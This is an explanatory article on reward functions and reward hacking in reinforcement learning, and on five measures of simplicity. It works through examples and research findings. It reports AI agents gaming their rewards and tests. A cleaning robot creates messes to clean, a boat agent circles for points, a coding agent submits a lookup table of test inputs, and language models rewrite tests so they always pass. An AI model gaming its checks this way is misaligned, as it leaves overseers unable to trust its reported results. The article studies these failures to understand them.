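# What "simple reward function" means, and why the measures of simplicity disagree about exploitability

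## What a reward function is and what it means to exploit one

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what an AI agent does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent acts, the reward function scores the result, and training adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's designers have to supply the rule, and it rarely covers everything they want, so an agent can earn a high score in a way that nobody intended. Researchers disagree about whether simple reward functions make this more or less likely, partly because different writers use "simple" for at least five different properties.

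### A robot that cleans an office

A standard example is the fictional office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The robot is the agent. At each step it is in some state (where it stands, where the messes are) and takes an action, such as wiping a desk. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training adjusts this rule. The reward function gives a number to each combination of state and action, such as 1 whenever the robot wipes up a mess and 0 otherwise.

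Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a policy is its average return. Suppose the office holds three messes, each takes one step to wipe up, and γ is 0.9. A robot that wipes up all three and stops earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that wipes up all three and then keeps knocking over cups and wiping up each spill earns a further 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … = 3.45, for a total of 6.16. So training favours the robot that spills things. Amodei and colleagues mention this failure, in which a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes may create work for itself. The gain depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the extra spilling and wiping adds only 0.08.

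The same vocabulary applies to language models. The model is the agent, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Often the model receives a single reward once the answer is complete, and the return is then equal to that reward.

### True rewards and proxies

The true reward is the reward function that would express what the designers want, and it is usually not available in full. The owner of the office does not care how many messes the robot wipes up, so the true reward there might be how happy the user would be after spending hours inspecting the result. Repeating that inspection for every training example is impractical, so designers train the robot on a proxy reward, a function that is easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

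Designers choose proxies for good reasons. In the traffic simulation studied in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the true reward is low total commute time and the proxy is average vehicle speed, and the two go together when people drive as they normally do. A proxy needs to rank outputs correctly, but its values don't have to be right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output and still ranks them all correctly, so optimizing it does no damage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering.

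One kind of proxy is a hand-written reward, a formula or scoring rule that a person sets in advance. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the example of the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it.

A reward model is a neural network that learns from preferences or labels to output a score, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for the score. To train its language model to be helpful, the company DeepSeek built a reward model from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model had picked the better answer in each pair (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

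A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer and returns a reward. For mathematics, DeepSeek used a program that compared the model's final answer with the known answer, and for programming problems it ran the model's code on test cases.

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria in plain language, and a language model usually judges whether an answer meets each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) scores answers on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, by adding up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and a perfect answer scores 1.

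Practitioners tend to prefer program verifiers when they are available. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a verifier returns the same score every time, needs almost no compute, and performs a known computation, whereas a reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can find. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks for that reason. Wang and colleagues are less comfortable with verifiers, because a check on only the final answer gives a lucky guess with an invented derivation the same reward as a proof. Rubrics suit open-ended work that no program can check. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) value rubrics for breaking an opaque score into criteria that people can read, but add that ambiguous wording also affects the training.

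### Reward hacking and optimization pressure

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls or does not rise. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI's agent circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Reward hacking is less visible with reward models. When DeepSeek trained a language model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek then used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning.

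These failures depend on optimization pressure, which is how hard the training process searches for a high proxy reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied this pressure in four simulated environments by changing the agent's model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

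Optimization pressure does not require training. In best-of-n selection, a fixed model produces n answers and a scorer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If one answer in a thousand exploits an error in the scorer, a batch of 4 has about a 0.4 percent chance of containing such an answer, and a batch of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance.

More recent evidence from coding agents complicates the link with capability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each individual feature, and withheld a second set of tests that used the same features in combination. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line lookup table of the test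 inputs as its compiler. Longer search did not close the gap. Stronger models, however, had smaller gaps than weaker ones, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues often saw. This may be partly because the gap also counts honest failures, in which a weak model can't make the parts of a large program work together but hasn't gamed the tests.

### Two meanings of "exploitable"

Calling a proxy exploitable can mean that a bad policy with a high score exists. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use "hackable" in this sense in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They assume nothing about the path training takes, because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are erratic, so nobody can count on it to miss a bad policy. The reward for wiping up messes is exploitable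 in this sense at any discount factor above zero, because a robot that keeps spilling and wiping always earns a little more than one that stops.

It can also mean that training, in practice, finds such a policy. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and call it hacking when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Without this requirement, the true reward with its sign reversed would count as a hackable proxy, though no designer would choose it. In this second sense, the office robot may behave well until it happens to knock over a cup during training and gets a point for cleaning up.

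*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward. In its experiment, a language model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. Every model could therefore earn the full proxy reward by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

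Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and six got better at arithmetic. Models that had not cheated were then trained on about 15,600 worked examples, roughly 1.2 percent of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning with the same proxy. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96 percent of problems in the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The loophole was the same throughout, but whether a model learned to exploit it depended on the model and on what it had seen earlier in training.

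Exploitability can mean either how far optimizing a proxy could lower the true reward or how far it actually does, and a claim about it needs to specify which. Wahi makes a similar distinction between the largest proxy error available anywhere in a class of policies and the error that a particular optimizer runs into. A training run without hacking is weak evidence that no hack exists, and a proof that a hack exists doesn't establish whether any realistic amount of training would reach it.

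### Two intuitions in one paper

Amodei and colleagues (2016) give reasons both for and against thinking that complicated rewards are worse. They write that reward hacking may do little harm in the relatively simple systems of the time, but could become more severe with "more complicated reward functions and agents that act over longer timescales". They also suggest, as a possible defence, combining several rewards, which "may be more difficult to hack and more robust". These could be separate physical implementations of one formula, or different proxies for the same informal goal, and the designer could average them or take the minimum.

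Suppose the robot's reward is the lower of two scores, one from its own camera and one from a person who looks at the room. The robot would then gain nothing by closing its eyes, but it could still gain by sweeping the dirt under a rug, since that improves both scores. The paper acknowledges that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. Designers do combine rewards to prevent exploitation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on training language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, describes a nine-to-one mixture of a five-part rubric and a rule-based verifier, with the verifier included to guard against reward hacking.

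The paper also compares reward hacks to software bugs, but this analogy concerns the complexity of the whole system, of which the reward function is only one part. Amodei and colleagues argue that just as bugs become more probable as a program grows more complex, a viable hack becomes more probable with the "complexity of the agent and its available strategies". For example, giving a robot a longer arm gives it more ways to cheat without making its one-line reward any more complicated.

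Designers also cannot always choose a simple reward. The robot sees only part of the office at any time. The paper notes that some function of its actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that this function often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use. A reward that refers to abstract concepts may need a neural network to recognise those concepts, and inputs crafted to fool the network can then produce the wrong reward.

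The warning about complicated rewards conflicts with the suggestion to combine several rewards only if a combination counts as more complicated than its parts, which depends on the measure. An average of two different proxies has more components than either alone, but two physical copies of one formula add hardly any new mathematics. Amodei and colleagues don't define "complicated", and at least five measures could apply. The number of terms is how many separately weighted components a reward function adds up. Sparsity is how few states, steps or weights have a nonzero value. Description length is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a stated language, that computes the function. Capacity is how many different patterns a class of functions can fit, so it describes a type of reward model, not a single function. Readability is how well a person can predict or check a reward function's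 output from its written form.

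## Five measures of simplicity

The five measures describe different kinds of object. Description length is a property of a single function, regardless of how it is written. The number of terms depends on both the function and a list of features, and sparsity depends on both the function and a choice of what to count. Capacity is a property of a whole class of functions, while readability depends on a piece of text and its reader. A programmer can therefore rewrite a reward function to be simpler or more complex by some of these measures without changing any of its scores.

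### Number of terms

Many reward functions are weighted sums of the form

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a feature, a number that describes the state, such as how many messes the robot has wiped up or how many cups it has broken. Each weight w sets how much that feature counts, and k is the number of terms. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a doctoral thesis on explaining agents' goals to people, defines reward complexity this way, as the number of features in the reward function.

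The number of terms, k, depends on which features the designer starts with. Suppose the office robot's reward has ten terms. The designer can define a new feature g that equals the whole weighted sum, so that R = 1 · g has one term and gives the same scores. Splitting "messes wiped up" into messes on desks, floors and windows turns one term into three. Comparing two rewards by k therefore makes sense only if both draw on the same list of features, fixed in advance. Abbeel and Ng state this assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where they suppose that an expert, such as a driver, is maximizing a linear combination of known features, and that the difficulty is in working out how the expert trades them off.

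Even with a fixed list, the count depends on how the formula is written. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes reward functions as code to explain an expert's behaviour. Its reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adds or subtracts 14 terms. In each of two pairs, the terms apply the same function to the same variable with different weights, so merging each pair gives an equivalent program with 12 terms. The program uses only nine of the robot's state variables, so counting each variable's whole contribution as one feature gives nine terms.

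### Sparsity

When a reward function assigns one reward to each state, its sparsity is the fraction of states with a nonzero reward. For example, a reward of 1 given only for reaching one particular square on a board of 100 squares has a sparsity of 1 percent. People also call a reward sparse when few steps of an episode earn anything, or when only a few of many candidate features have nonzero weights. This last sense is the same as the number of terms.

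Counting steps can give a very different answer from counting states, because the share of steps that earn reward depends on the policy as well as on the reward function. If the office robot wipes up its three messes in 100 steps and stops, it earns reward on 3 percent of its steps. Under the same reward function, the robot that keeps knocking over cups and wiping up the spills earns reward on about half of its steps.

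Sparsity entered the study of reward functions partly through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and always contains useless reward functions, such as one that gives every state the same reward and so makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function that separates the expert's actions from the alternatives as clearly as possible while staying sparse.

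Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method in full. For each state, it takes the margin, which is the value of the expert's action minus the value of the best alternative. It then looks for the reward function r that makes

(sum of the margins over all states) − λ · (sum of |r(s)| over all states)

as large as possible, on the conditions that the expert's policy is optimal under r and that no reward exceeds a fixed bound. The second part is the penalty. The number λ sets its strength. Penalizing the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzero states keeps the problem convex, which means that any local best solution is also the global one, and it still drives many rewards to exactly zero.

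A small invented case shows what the penalty does. An office has a hall, a laboratory and a kitchen, a robot can move from any room to any other in one step or stay where it is, and the expert always goes to the kitchen and stays there. The margin in every room then works out as the kitchen's reward minus the higher of the other two rewards. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the solution depends on λ as follows:

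| Strength of the penalty | Hall | Laboratory | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| λ between 1.5 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| λ above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would call the middle row the simple reward. Above λ = 3, the penalty outweighs everything else and the method returns a reward of zero everywhere, which is uninformative. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and recommend searching for a λ just below it.

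The first two rows also show a weakness of sparsity as a measure. Doubling the rewards in the middle row and subtracting 1 gives the top row. For a robot that works indefinitely, both rows give the same ranking of policies, yet one has a nonzero reward in every room and the other in only one room out of three. Sparsity therefore depends on where the designer puts zero. Reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way to speed up learning, can also turn a sparse reward into a dense one.

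The sum of absolute values doesn't always track the count. A reward of 10 in one state adds 10 to the penalty, while rewards of 0.1 in 50 states add only 5, so the less sparse reward gets the smaller penalty. The method can still recover a reward close to the original. On a 16-by-16 grid where one move in ten went in a random direction, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would be a perfect match up to scale, and a random reward would score about 0). The best action under the recovered reward matched the true best action in 94 percent of states.

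### Description length

The description length of a reward function R in a programming language L is

K_L(R) = the length in bits of the shortest program in L that computes R

This quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. It doesn't depend on how a reward function is written. The 14-piece Hopper reward and its 12-piece equivalent have the same description length, because the same shortest program produces both. It also reflects regularities that a count of terms or nonzero states would miss. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) gives the example of the sequence 1234567891011…, which has no obvious statistical pattern but can be generated by a very short program. Similarly, a table of rewards for 10,000 states could look patternless but follow a one-line rule.

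Most reward tables have no short rule that generates them. With 1,000 states and a reward of 0 or 1 in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reward functions but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. So fewer than one in a thousand of these functions can be compressed by 11 bits or more.

The definition mentions a language, and the invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

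|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for B in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in B gives a program in A, so the length in A exceeds the length in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on x.

The theorem is of little help with short rewards. Suppose c is 50,000 bits, and two hand-written rewards take 200 and 900 bits in language A. The theorem allows either of them to be the shorter one in language B. An ordering in A is certain to hold in B only if the gap is larger than 2c, here 100,000 bits. That may be enough to show that a reward model with billions of parameters is more complex than a one-line formula, provided no short program generates those parameters, but it isn't enough to rank two such formulas. Armstrong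 and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that one could design a language that gives any chosen object the code "0". They call the question of which languages are reasonable a long-standing open problem.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary programming. A reward function that makes a single call to a language model to grade an answer takes one line if the model counts as part of the programming language. If it doesn't, the program has to include all of the model's parameters and is no longer short.

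Nobody can compute description length in general. It can only be approximated from above, as Stefansson and Johansson explain. A 300-bit program for a reward function proves that the function's description length is at most 300 bits. Proving that it is exactly 300 would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling which of those will run forever without producing an answer. Researchers therefore estimate description length, for example with a standard compression program. A claim that a reward is simple in this sense can be proved, but a claim that a particular reward is complex usually rests on nobody having found a shorter program.

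A short reward can still require complicated behaviour. In chess, the reward "1 for winning, 0 otherwise" fits on one line, but a policy that earns it against strong opponents needs a longer description. Stefansson and Johansson measure the complexity of the agent's behaviour rather than the reward. They subtract a multiple of the description length of the agent's actions from its total reward, to find plans that are both good and regular.

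Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the shortest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not help to pick out good rewards. They consider an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves in every situation and wants to work out what the person values. Since people make mistakes, the observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p, the rule by which the person turns the reward into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the observed behaviour.

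If a planner p and a reward R fit the observed behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the original behaviour. For example, a person who walks to the kitchen for coffee may like coffee and be good at getting it, but the observations fit equally well with someone who hates coffee and reliably chooses the worst available action. The second description needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so the two pairs have comparable length in any reasonable language, although their rewards are exact opposites.

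The shortest explanations are even worse. One pairs a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour with a reward of zero everywhere. Another pairs a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Both are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself, which is close to the minimum for any pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would accept is longer because it has to include a lot of information about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Unlike the result about reversing signs, which is proved, this last claim is a conjecture with qualitative support.

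The theorem is about pairs of planners and rewards, but the point is easier to show for a reward function alone, because adding one instruction to any program for R gives a program for −R. Reversing the sign also leaves the number of terms and the number of nonzero states unchanged. A good reward and its opposite are therefore about equally simple by all three measures. This doesn't settle whether simple rewards are easier or harder to exploit.

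### Capacity

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the standard measure of capacity for classes of functions with two possible outputs, such as pass and fail. There are 2ⁿ ways to mark n inputs pass or fail. A class shatters those inputs if, for each of these ways, it contains a function that marks them that way. The VC dimension is the largest n for which the class shatters some set of n inputs.

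One class of rewards passes an answer if it has at least t words, where t can be any number. This class can shatter a single answer of 100 words, since t = 50 passes it and t = 150 fails it. It cannot shatter two answers, because no value of t passes the shorter one and fails the longer one, so its VC dimension is 1. A class that allows both a minimum and a maximum length has a VC dimension of 2. It can shatter two answers of different lengths but not three, because it cannot pass the shortest and longest answers while failing the one in between.

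Reward models usually give a score on a continuous scale, but comparing two scores gives a binary output, namely whether answer A scores higher than answer B. For weighted sums of k fixed features, the VC dimension of these comparisons is at most k. Having few terms therefore guarantees low capacity in this case, but other classes with few adjustable numbers can have high capacity.

A standard counterexample is the class of rewards that pass an input x if sin(ωx) is above zero. Each reward has one term, and the whole class has one adjustable number, ω, but its VC dimension is infinite. The inputs 0.1 and 0.01 help show why. The sine is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and then repeats.

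| Wanted result for 0.1 and 0.01 | ω | ω × 0.1 | ω × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | π | 0.1π | 0.01π |
| fail, pass | 11π | 1.1π | 0.11π |
| pass, fail | 101π | 10.1π | 1.01π |
| fail, fail | 111π | 11.1π | 1.11π |

All four patterns are possible. A third input, 0.001, works the same way: adding 1000π to ω moves its angle by π, which turns a pass into a fail. The same addition moves the angles for 0.1 and 0.01 by 100π and 10π, which are whole numbers of cycles, so their results don't change. Each smaller input adds another digit to ω without changing the results for larger inputs. The digits for larger inputs also shift the angles of smaller ones, but these shifts never add up to more than about 0.11π, too little to change a sign. So for any n, the class can shatter n inputs.

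The digits of ω store the information needed to fit the results. Fitting n arbitrary results takes an ω with n + 1 digits, so the description length of the fitted function grows by roughly one bit for each result. Other members of the class, such as the one with ω = 1, have very short descriptions. Capacity therefore tells us little about an individual reward function. The same function can belong to both a tiny class and an enormous one, and its capacity depends on which class the designer searched.

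Capacity matters because it determines how many examples a learner needs. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, quote the standard result for a class with finite VC dimension d. Suppose a learner picks a function from the class that agrees with all its training examples. To have an error rate of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs no more than

m = (4/ε) · (d · log(12/ε) + log(2/δ))

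examples. With both ε and δ at 5 percent and logarithms to base 2, a class with d = 10 needs at most about 6,750 examples, and a class with d = 100 about 64,000. For the sine class, d is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee at all.

A related formula connects capacity with description length. For a finite class H, Li and colleagues give the bound m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ). There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of at most 100 bits, so a learner restricted to rewards with such programs needs at most about 1,460 examples for the same 5 percent guarantee. A reward with a short description therefore needs less data to learn. Li and colleagues add that counting written length instead of Kolmogorov complexity can spoil the bound if the notation is wasteful.

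These guarantees have two conditions that matter for exploitability. First, the class must contain the function that produced the labels. A simple class that leaves out the true reward fails this condition, however many examples the learner sees. Second, the learner must be tested on the same distribution that its training examples came from. The guarantees hold for every possible distribution, but they don't cover a change of distribution between training and testing.

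Reinforcement learning breaks the second condition by design. Suppose a reward model learns from answers that a language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and misjudges 1 percent of such answers. The guarantee covers that error rate. Training then makes the language model produce more of whatever scores highly, which may include bad answers that the reward model overrates. If the language model ends up producing only those answers, the reward model is wrong about all of them. This does not contradict the theorem, because the answers no longer come from the original distribution. A low-capacity class might generalize better to unfamiliar answers than a high-capacity class, but this would need separate evidence.

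### Readability

Readability has no agreed formula. Researchers measure it by giving people a description and recording how many questions about it they answer correctly, how long they take and how hard they find the task. The result depends on the reader, the text and the question.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished between whether a person can simulate the whole model, working through every step from input to output in a reasonable time, and whether each part of the model makes sense by itself. In a rubric with 300 plainly worded criteria, each criterion makes sense by itself, but a person would struggle to work through them all in a reasonable time. The Hopper reward in *GRACE* has the opposite problem. Its value is easy to calculate by hand, but it refers to the robot's state variables by number, so a reader learns that positive values of "feature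 5" earn a bonus without learning what the robot would be doing.

That program also shows that readable text can mislead. The first comment in the code describes a strong bonus for negative values of features 0 and 1. The lines below it add twice the minimum of zero and the feature value, so a value of −1 adds −2, which is a penalty. A reader who trusts the comment would predict the opposite of what the code rewards.

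What makes a text hard to use is partly an empirical question. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) hypothesizes that several factors matter: what the basic units of an explanation are, how many there are, whether they build on one another, and whether they combine in linear or otherwise natural ways. The number of terms corresponds only to the number of units.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested some of these factors in six online experiments. Participants read sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine that suited a fictional alien, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They then used the rules to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether a recommendation would still be right after one fact had changed. The rules resemble a hand-written reward with several cases,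 although they were not reward functions.

Each additional line of rules added about 1 second to the time people needed for a correct answer, each additional item in a rule's conclusion added about 2 seconds, and each new concept added about 6. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no statistically significant effect. People were also faster when a recurring combination of conditions was written out in full in the rules than when it was named and defined separately, by about 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 in the medical one. These results are relevant to folding ten features into one, which reduces the number of terms but gives the reader a new concept to learn.

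None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suspect this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty appeared as extra time. The sample was also selective, because they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. However, participants made more errors and took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer when they had to say whether a change would alter the result than when they had to predict a recommendation. Someone checking a reward function for loopholes has to answer the harder kind of question, such as whether the score would stay the same if the robot hid the dirt.

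Studies with actual reward functions partly support these findings. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that rewards with more features were associated with a higher workload and poorer understanding. Telling people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Grouping features into broader abstractions was next best for understanding, and it reduced the workload when there were many features. An abstraction helps by letting people ignore detail. The alien experiments seem to conflict with this result because new concepts made explanations harder to use, but Lage and colleagues designed their questions so that people had to work through every concept.

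In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Sanneman, Tucker and Shah measured how much detail people can do without. They gave each square of a 5-by-5 grid a reward between −1 and 1 and showed participants a simplified map that grouped the squares into between one and eight regions. The complexity of a map was the number of bits it conveyed about a square's location, so two regions of equal size would convey 1 bit and four would convey 2. Its distortion was the mean squared error in guessing a square's reward from its region. Both numbers describe the simplified map, and the underlying reward function can be much more complicated.

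They tested understanding in two ways. In the ranking test, participants put features in order of importance. The score was the number of pairwise comparisons that the participant's order and the true order had in common, divided by the number of comparisons that appeared in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, the two orders share two comparisons out of four, for a score of 0.5. In the route test, participants drew the best path they could find, and the score was

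1 − (R(best) − R(participant)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

where R is the total reward along a path. A perfect route scores 1 and the worst possible route scores 0.

Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment, and the analysis included 45 of them. On a grid with random rewards, higher distortion went with lower scores in both the ranking test (a correlation of −0.83) and the route test (−0.68), and more complex maps went with a higher workload (0.53). On a second grid, where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, distortion also hurt understanding, but the link between complexity and workload was weaker (0.23) and not statistically significant. Both grids have 25 squares, but the second has a much shorter description. The weaker link might mean that people cope better with detail when it follows a pattern, but the study did not test this.

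Learned reward models pose a harder problem, because nobody can predict a score by reading billions of parameters. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore explains a reward model by example, showing two short stretches of behaviour that start from the same situation, with the average reward for each. The paper tested whether these explanations helped a neural network, standing in for a person, predict the rewards for new behaviour. They improved its predictions but did not make them perfect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* studied how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. A display of what the agent was attending to and a chart of the types of reward it expected led to a statistically significant improvement over no explanation only when participants had both.

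Even for a small reward function, a reader can understand one aspect and miss another. When Sanneman and colleagues combined their two grids, the fitted line predicted a nearly perfect route score for a map with no distortion, but a ranking score of only 0.35. In another experiment with 47 people, where rewards depended on colours, distortion was related to how well people ranked the features but not to how well they chose a route. Finding an exploit depends mostly on knowing what behaviour a reward will produce, which is a different skill from knowing which features matter most.

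## Seven reward functions ranked by the five measures

Take a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. At each step a robot moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays where it is, and it also stays put if it runs into an end wall. It works indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.9. Counting a stay as a step from a cell to itself, there are 28 possible steps. Seven reward functions could score this robot:

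- (a) pays 1 for every step that ends in cell 9 and 0 for every other step.
- (b) pays the same as (a) plus a shaping term, 0.9·Φ(next cell) − Φ(cell), where the potential Φ is the cell number divided by 9. Moving right from cell 0 earns 0.1.
- (c) is a price list. Ending a step in cells 0 to 9 pays 0.37, 0.82, 0.15, 0.64, 0.91, 0.28, 0.53, 0.16, 0.79 and 0.46.
- (d) puts the cell number and a 64-bit seed through a hash function, a routine that scrambles its input into random-looking bits, and pays one bit of the result. Suppose the seed makes it pay 1 in cells 0, 2, 3, 7 and 8.
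- (e) is a neural network with 10,000 weights that outputs exactly what (a) does.
- (f) adds up four named features: 1 for being at the charger (cell 9), −0.1 for moving, −0.2 for standing on the wet floor (cell 4) and −0.1 for blocking the doorway (cell 6).
- (g) gives a large language model the sentence "The robot should go to the end of the corridor and wait there" and pays the model's grade, from 0 to 1.

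The table scores all seven. It is an invented illustration, not a published result.

| Reward | Terms | Steps with nonzero reward, of 28 | Description length in bits, at most | Capacity (class searched) | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) goal | 1 | 2 | 104 | 1 (any one goal cell) | easy |
| (b) goal plus shaping | 2 | 27 | 208 | 1 (any one goal cell, same Φ) | moderate |
| (c) price list | 10 | 28 | 376 | 10 (any ten prices) | easy to look up, hard to plan with |
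| (d) hash bit | 1 | 14 | 136 | 10 (any seed) | unreadable |
| (e) network | 3,333 | 2 | 104 | 10 (any weights) | unreadable |
| (f) four features | 4 | 21 | 376 | 4 (any four weights) | easy |
| (g) sentence and judge | 1 | depends on the judge | 488 without the judge, about 112 billion with it | 10 (any sentence, if the judge obeys it) | easy sentence, uncertain scores |

The description lengths come from plain Python programs, at 8 bits per character. Reward (a) takes 13 characters, `lambda t:t==9`, where t is the cell in which the step ends. These lengths are upper bounds. Storing the ten prices in (c) as ten single characters would cut its length from 376 bits to 232. Another programming language could also reorder lengths this close together. Capacity is defined for a class of functions, so each row names a class that a designer might have searched and gives its VC dimension. A step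 passes if it earns more than 0.5. The readability column is a judgement, and nobody has tested readers on these rewards.

Reward (a) ranks first or joint first in every column, but the order of the rest depends on the measure. The hash reward (d) ranks above the four-feature reward (f) on terms, sparsity and description length, but below it on capacity and readability.

The price list (c) and the four-feature reward (f) have the same bound on description length, but (f) is much easier to plan with. It is easy to see that (f) sends the robot to the charger. Under the price list, a robot in cell 1 does better by staying there than by walking to cell 4, though a reader might expect it to go to cell 4 because the reward there is highest. Staying in cell 1 gives 0.82 per step, for a return of 8.2. Walking to cell 4 and staying there returns only 8.1, because the robot passes through cells with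 lower rewards on the way.

### One function as a formula and as a network

Rewards (a) and (e) are equal at every step in the corridor. The network in (e) has one input, 3,333 hidden units and one output, with 10,000 parameters in total. One hidden unit computes the larger of 0 and the cell number minus 8, which is 1 in cell 9 and 0 elsewhere. The other 3,332 units cancel out in pairs.

Storing the weights at 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits. But description length is a property of the function, so the 13-character program gives the network the same bound of 104 bits. The number of terms and readability depend on the written form, so they differ between (a) and (e). Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that a neural network's true complexity can be far below what its number of parameters suggests. They built a highly compressible network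 by hand for an algorithmic task, and their training objective favoured it, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

In this corridor, (a) and (e) are equally exploitable because training uses only the scores. They can still give different scores on new inputs. If someone extends the corridor to cell 10, the formula scores that cell 0 and the network scores it 2, so a robot trained on the network's scores would walk past the goal.

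Capacity differs instead because the designer searched different classes. Suppose a learner must find a pass-or-fail rule that fits labelled cells. If the rule must have exactly one goal cell, the bound for finite classes shows that 106 examples are enough for a 5 percent error rate with 95 percent confidence. If the learner may choose any of the 1,024 ways to mark ten cells, as the network can, the bound is 199, even though both learners might end up with the same rule.

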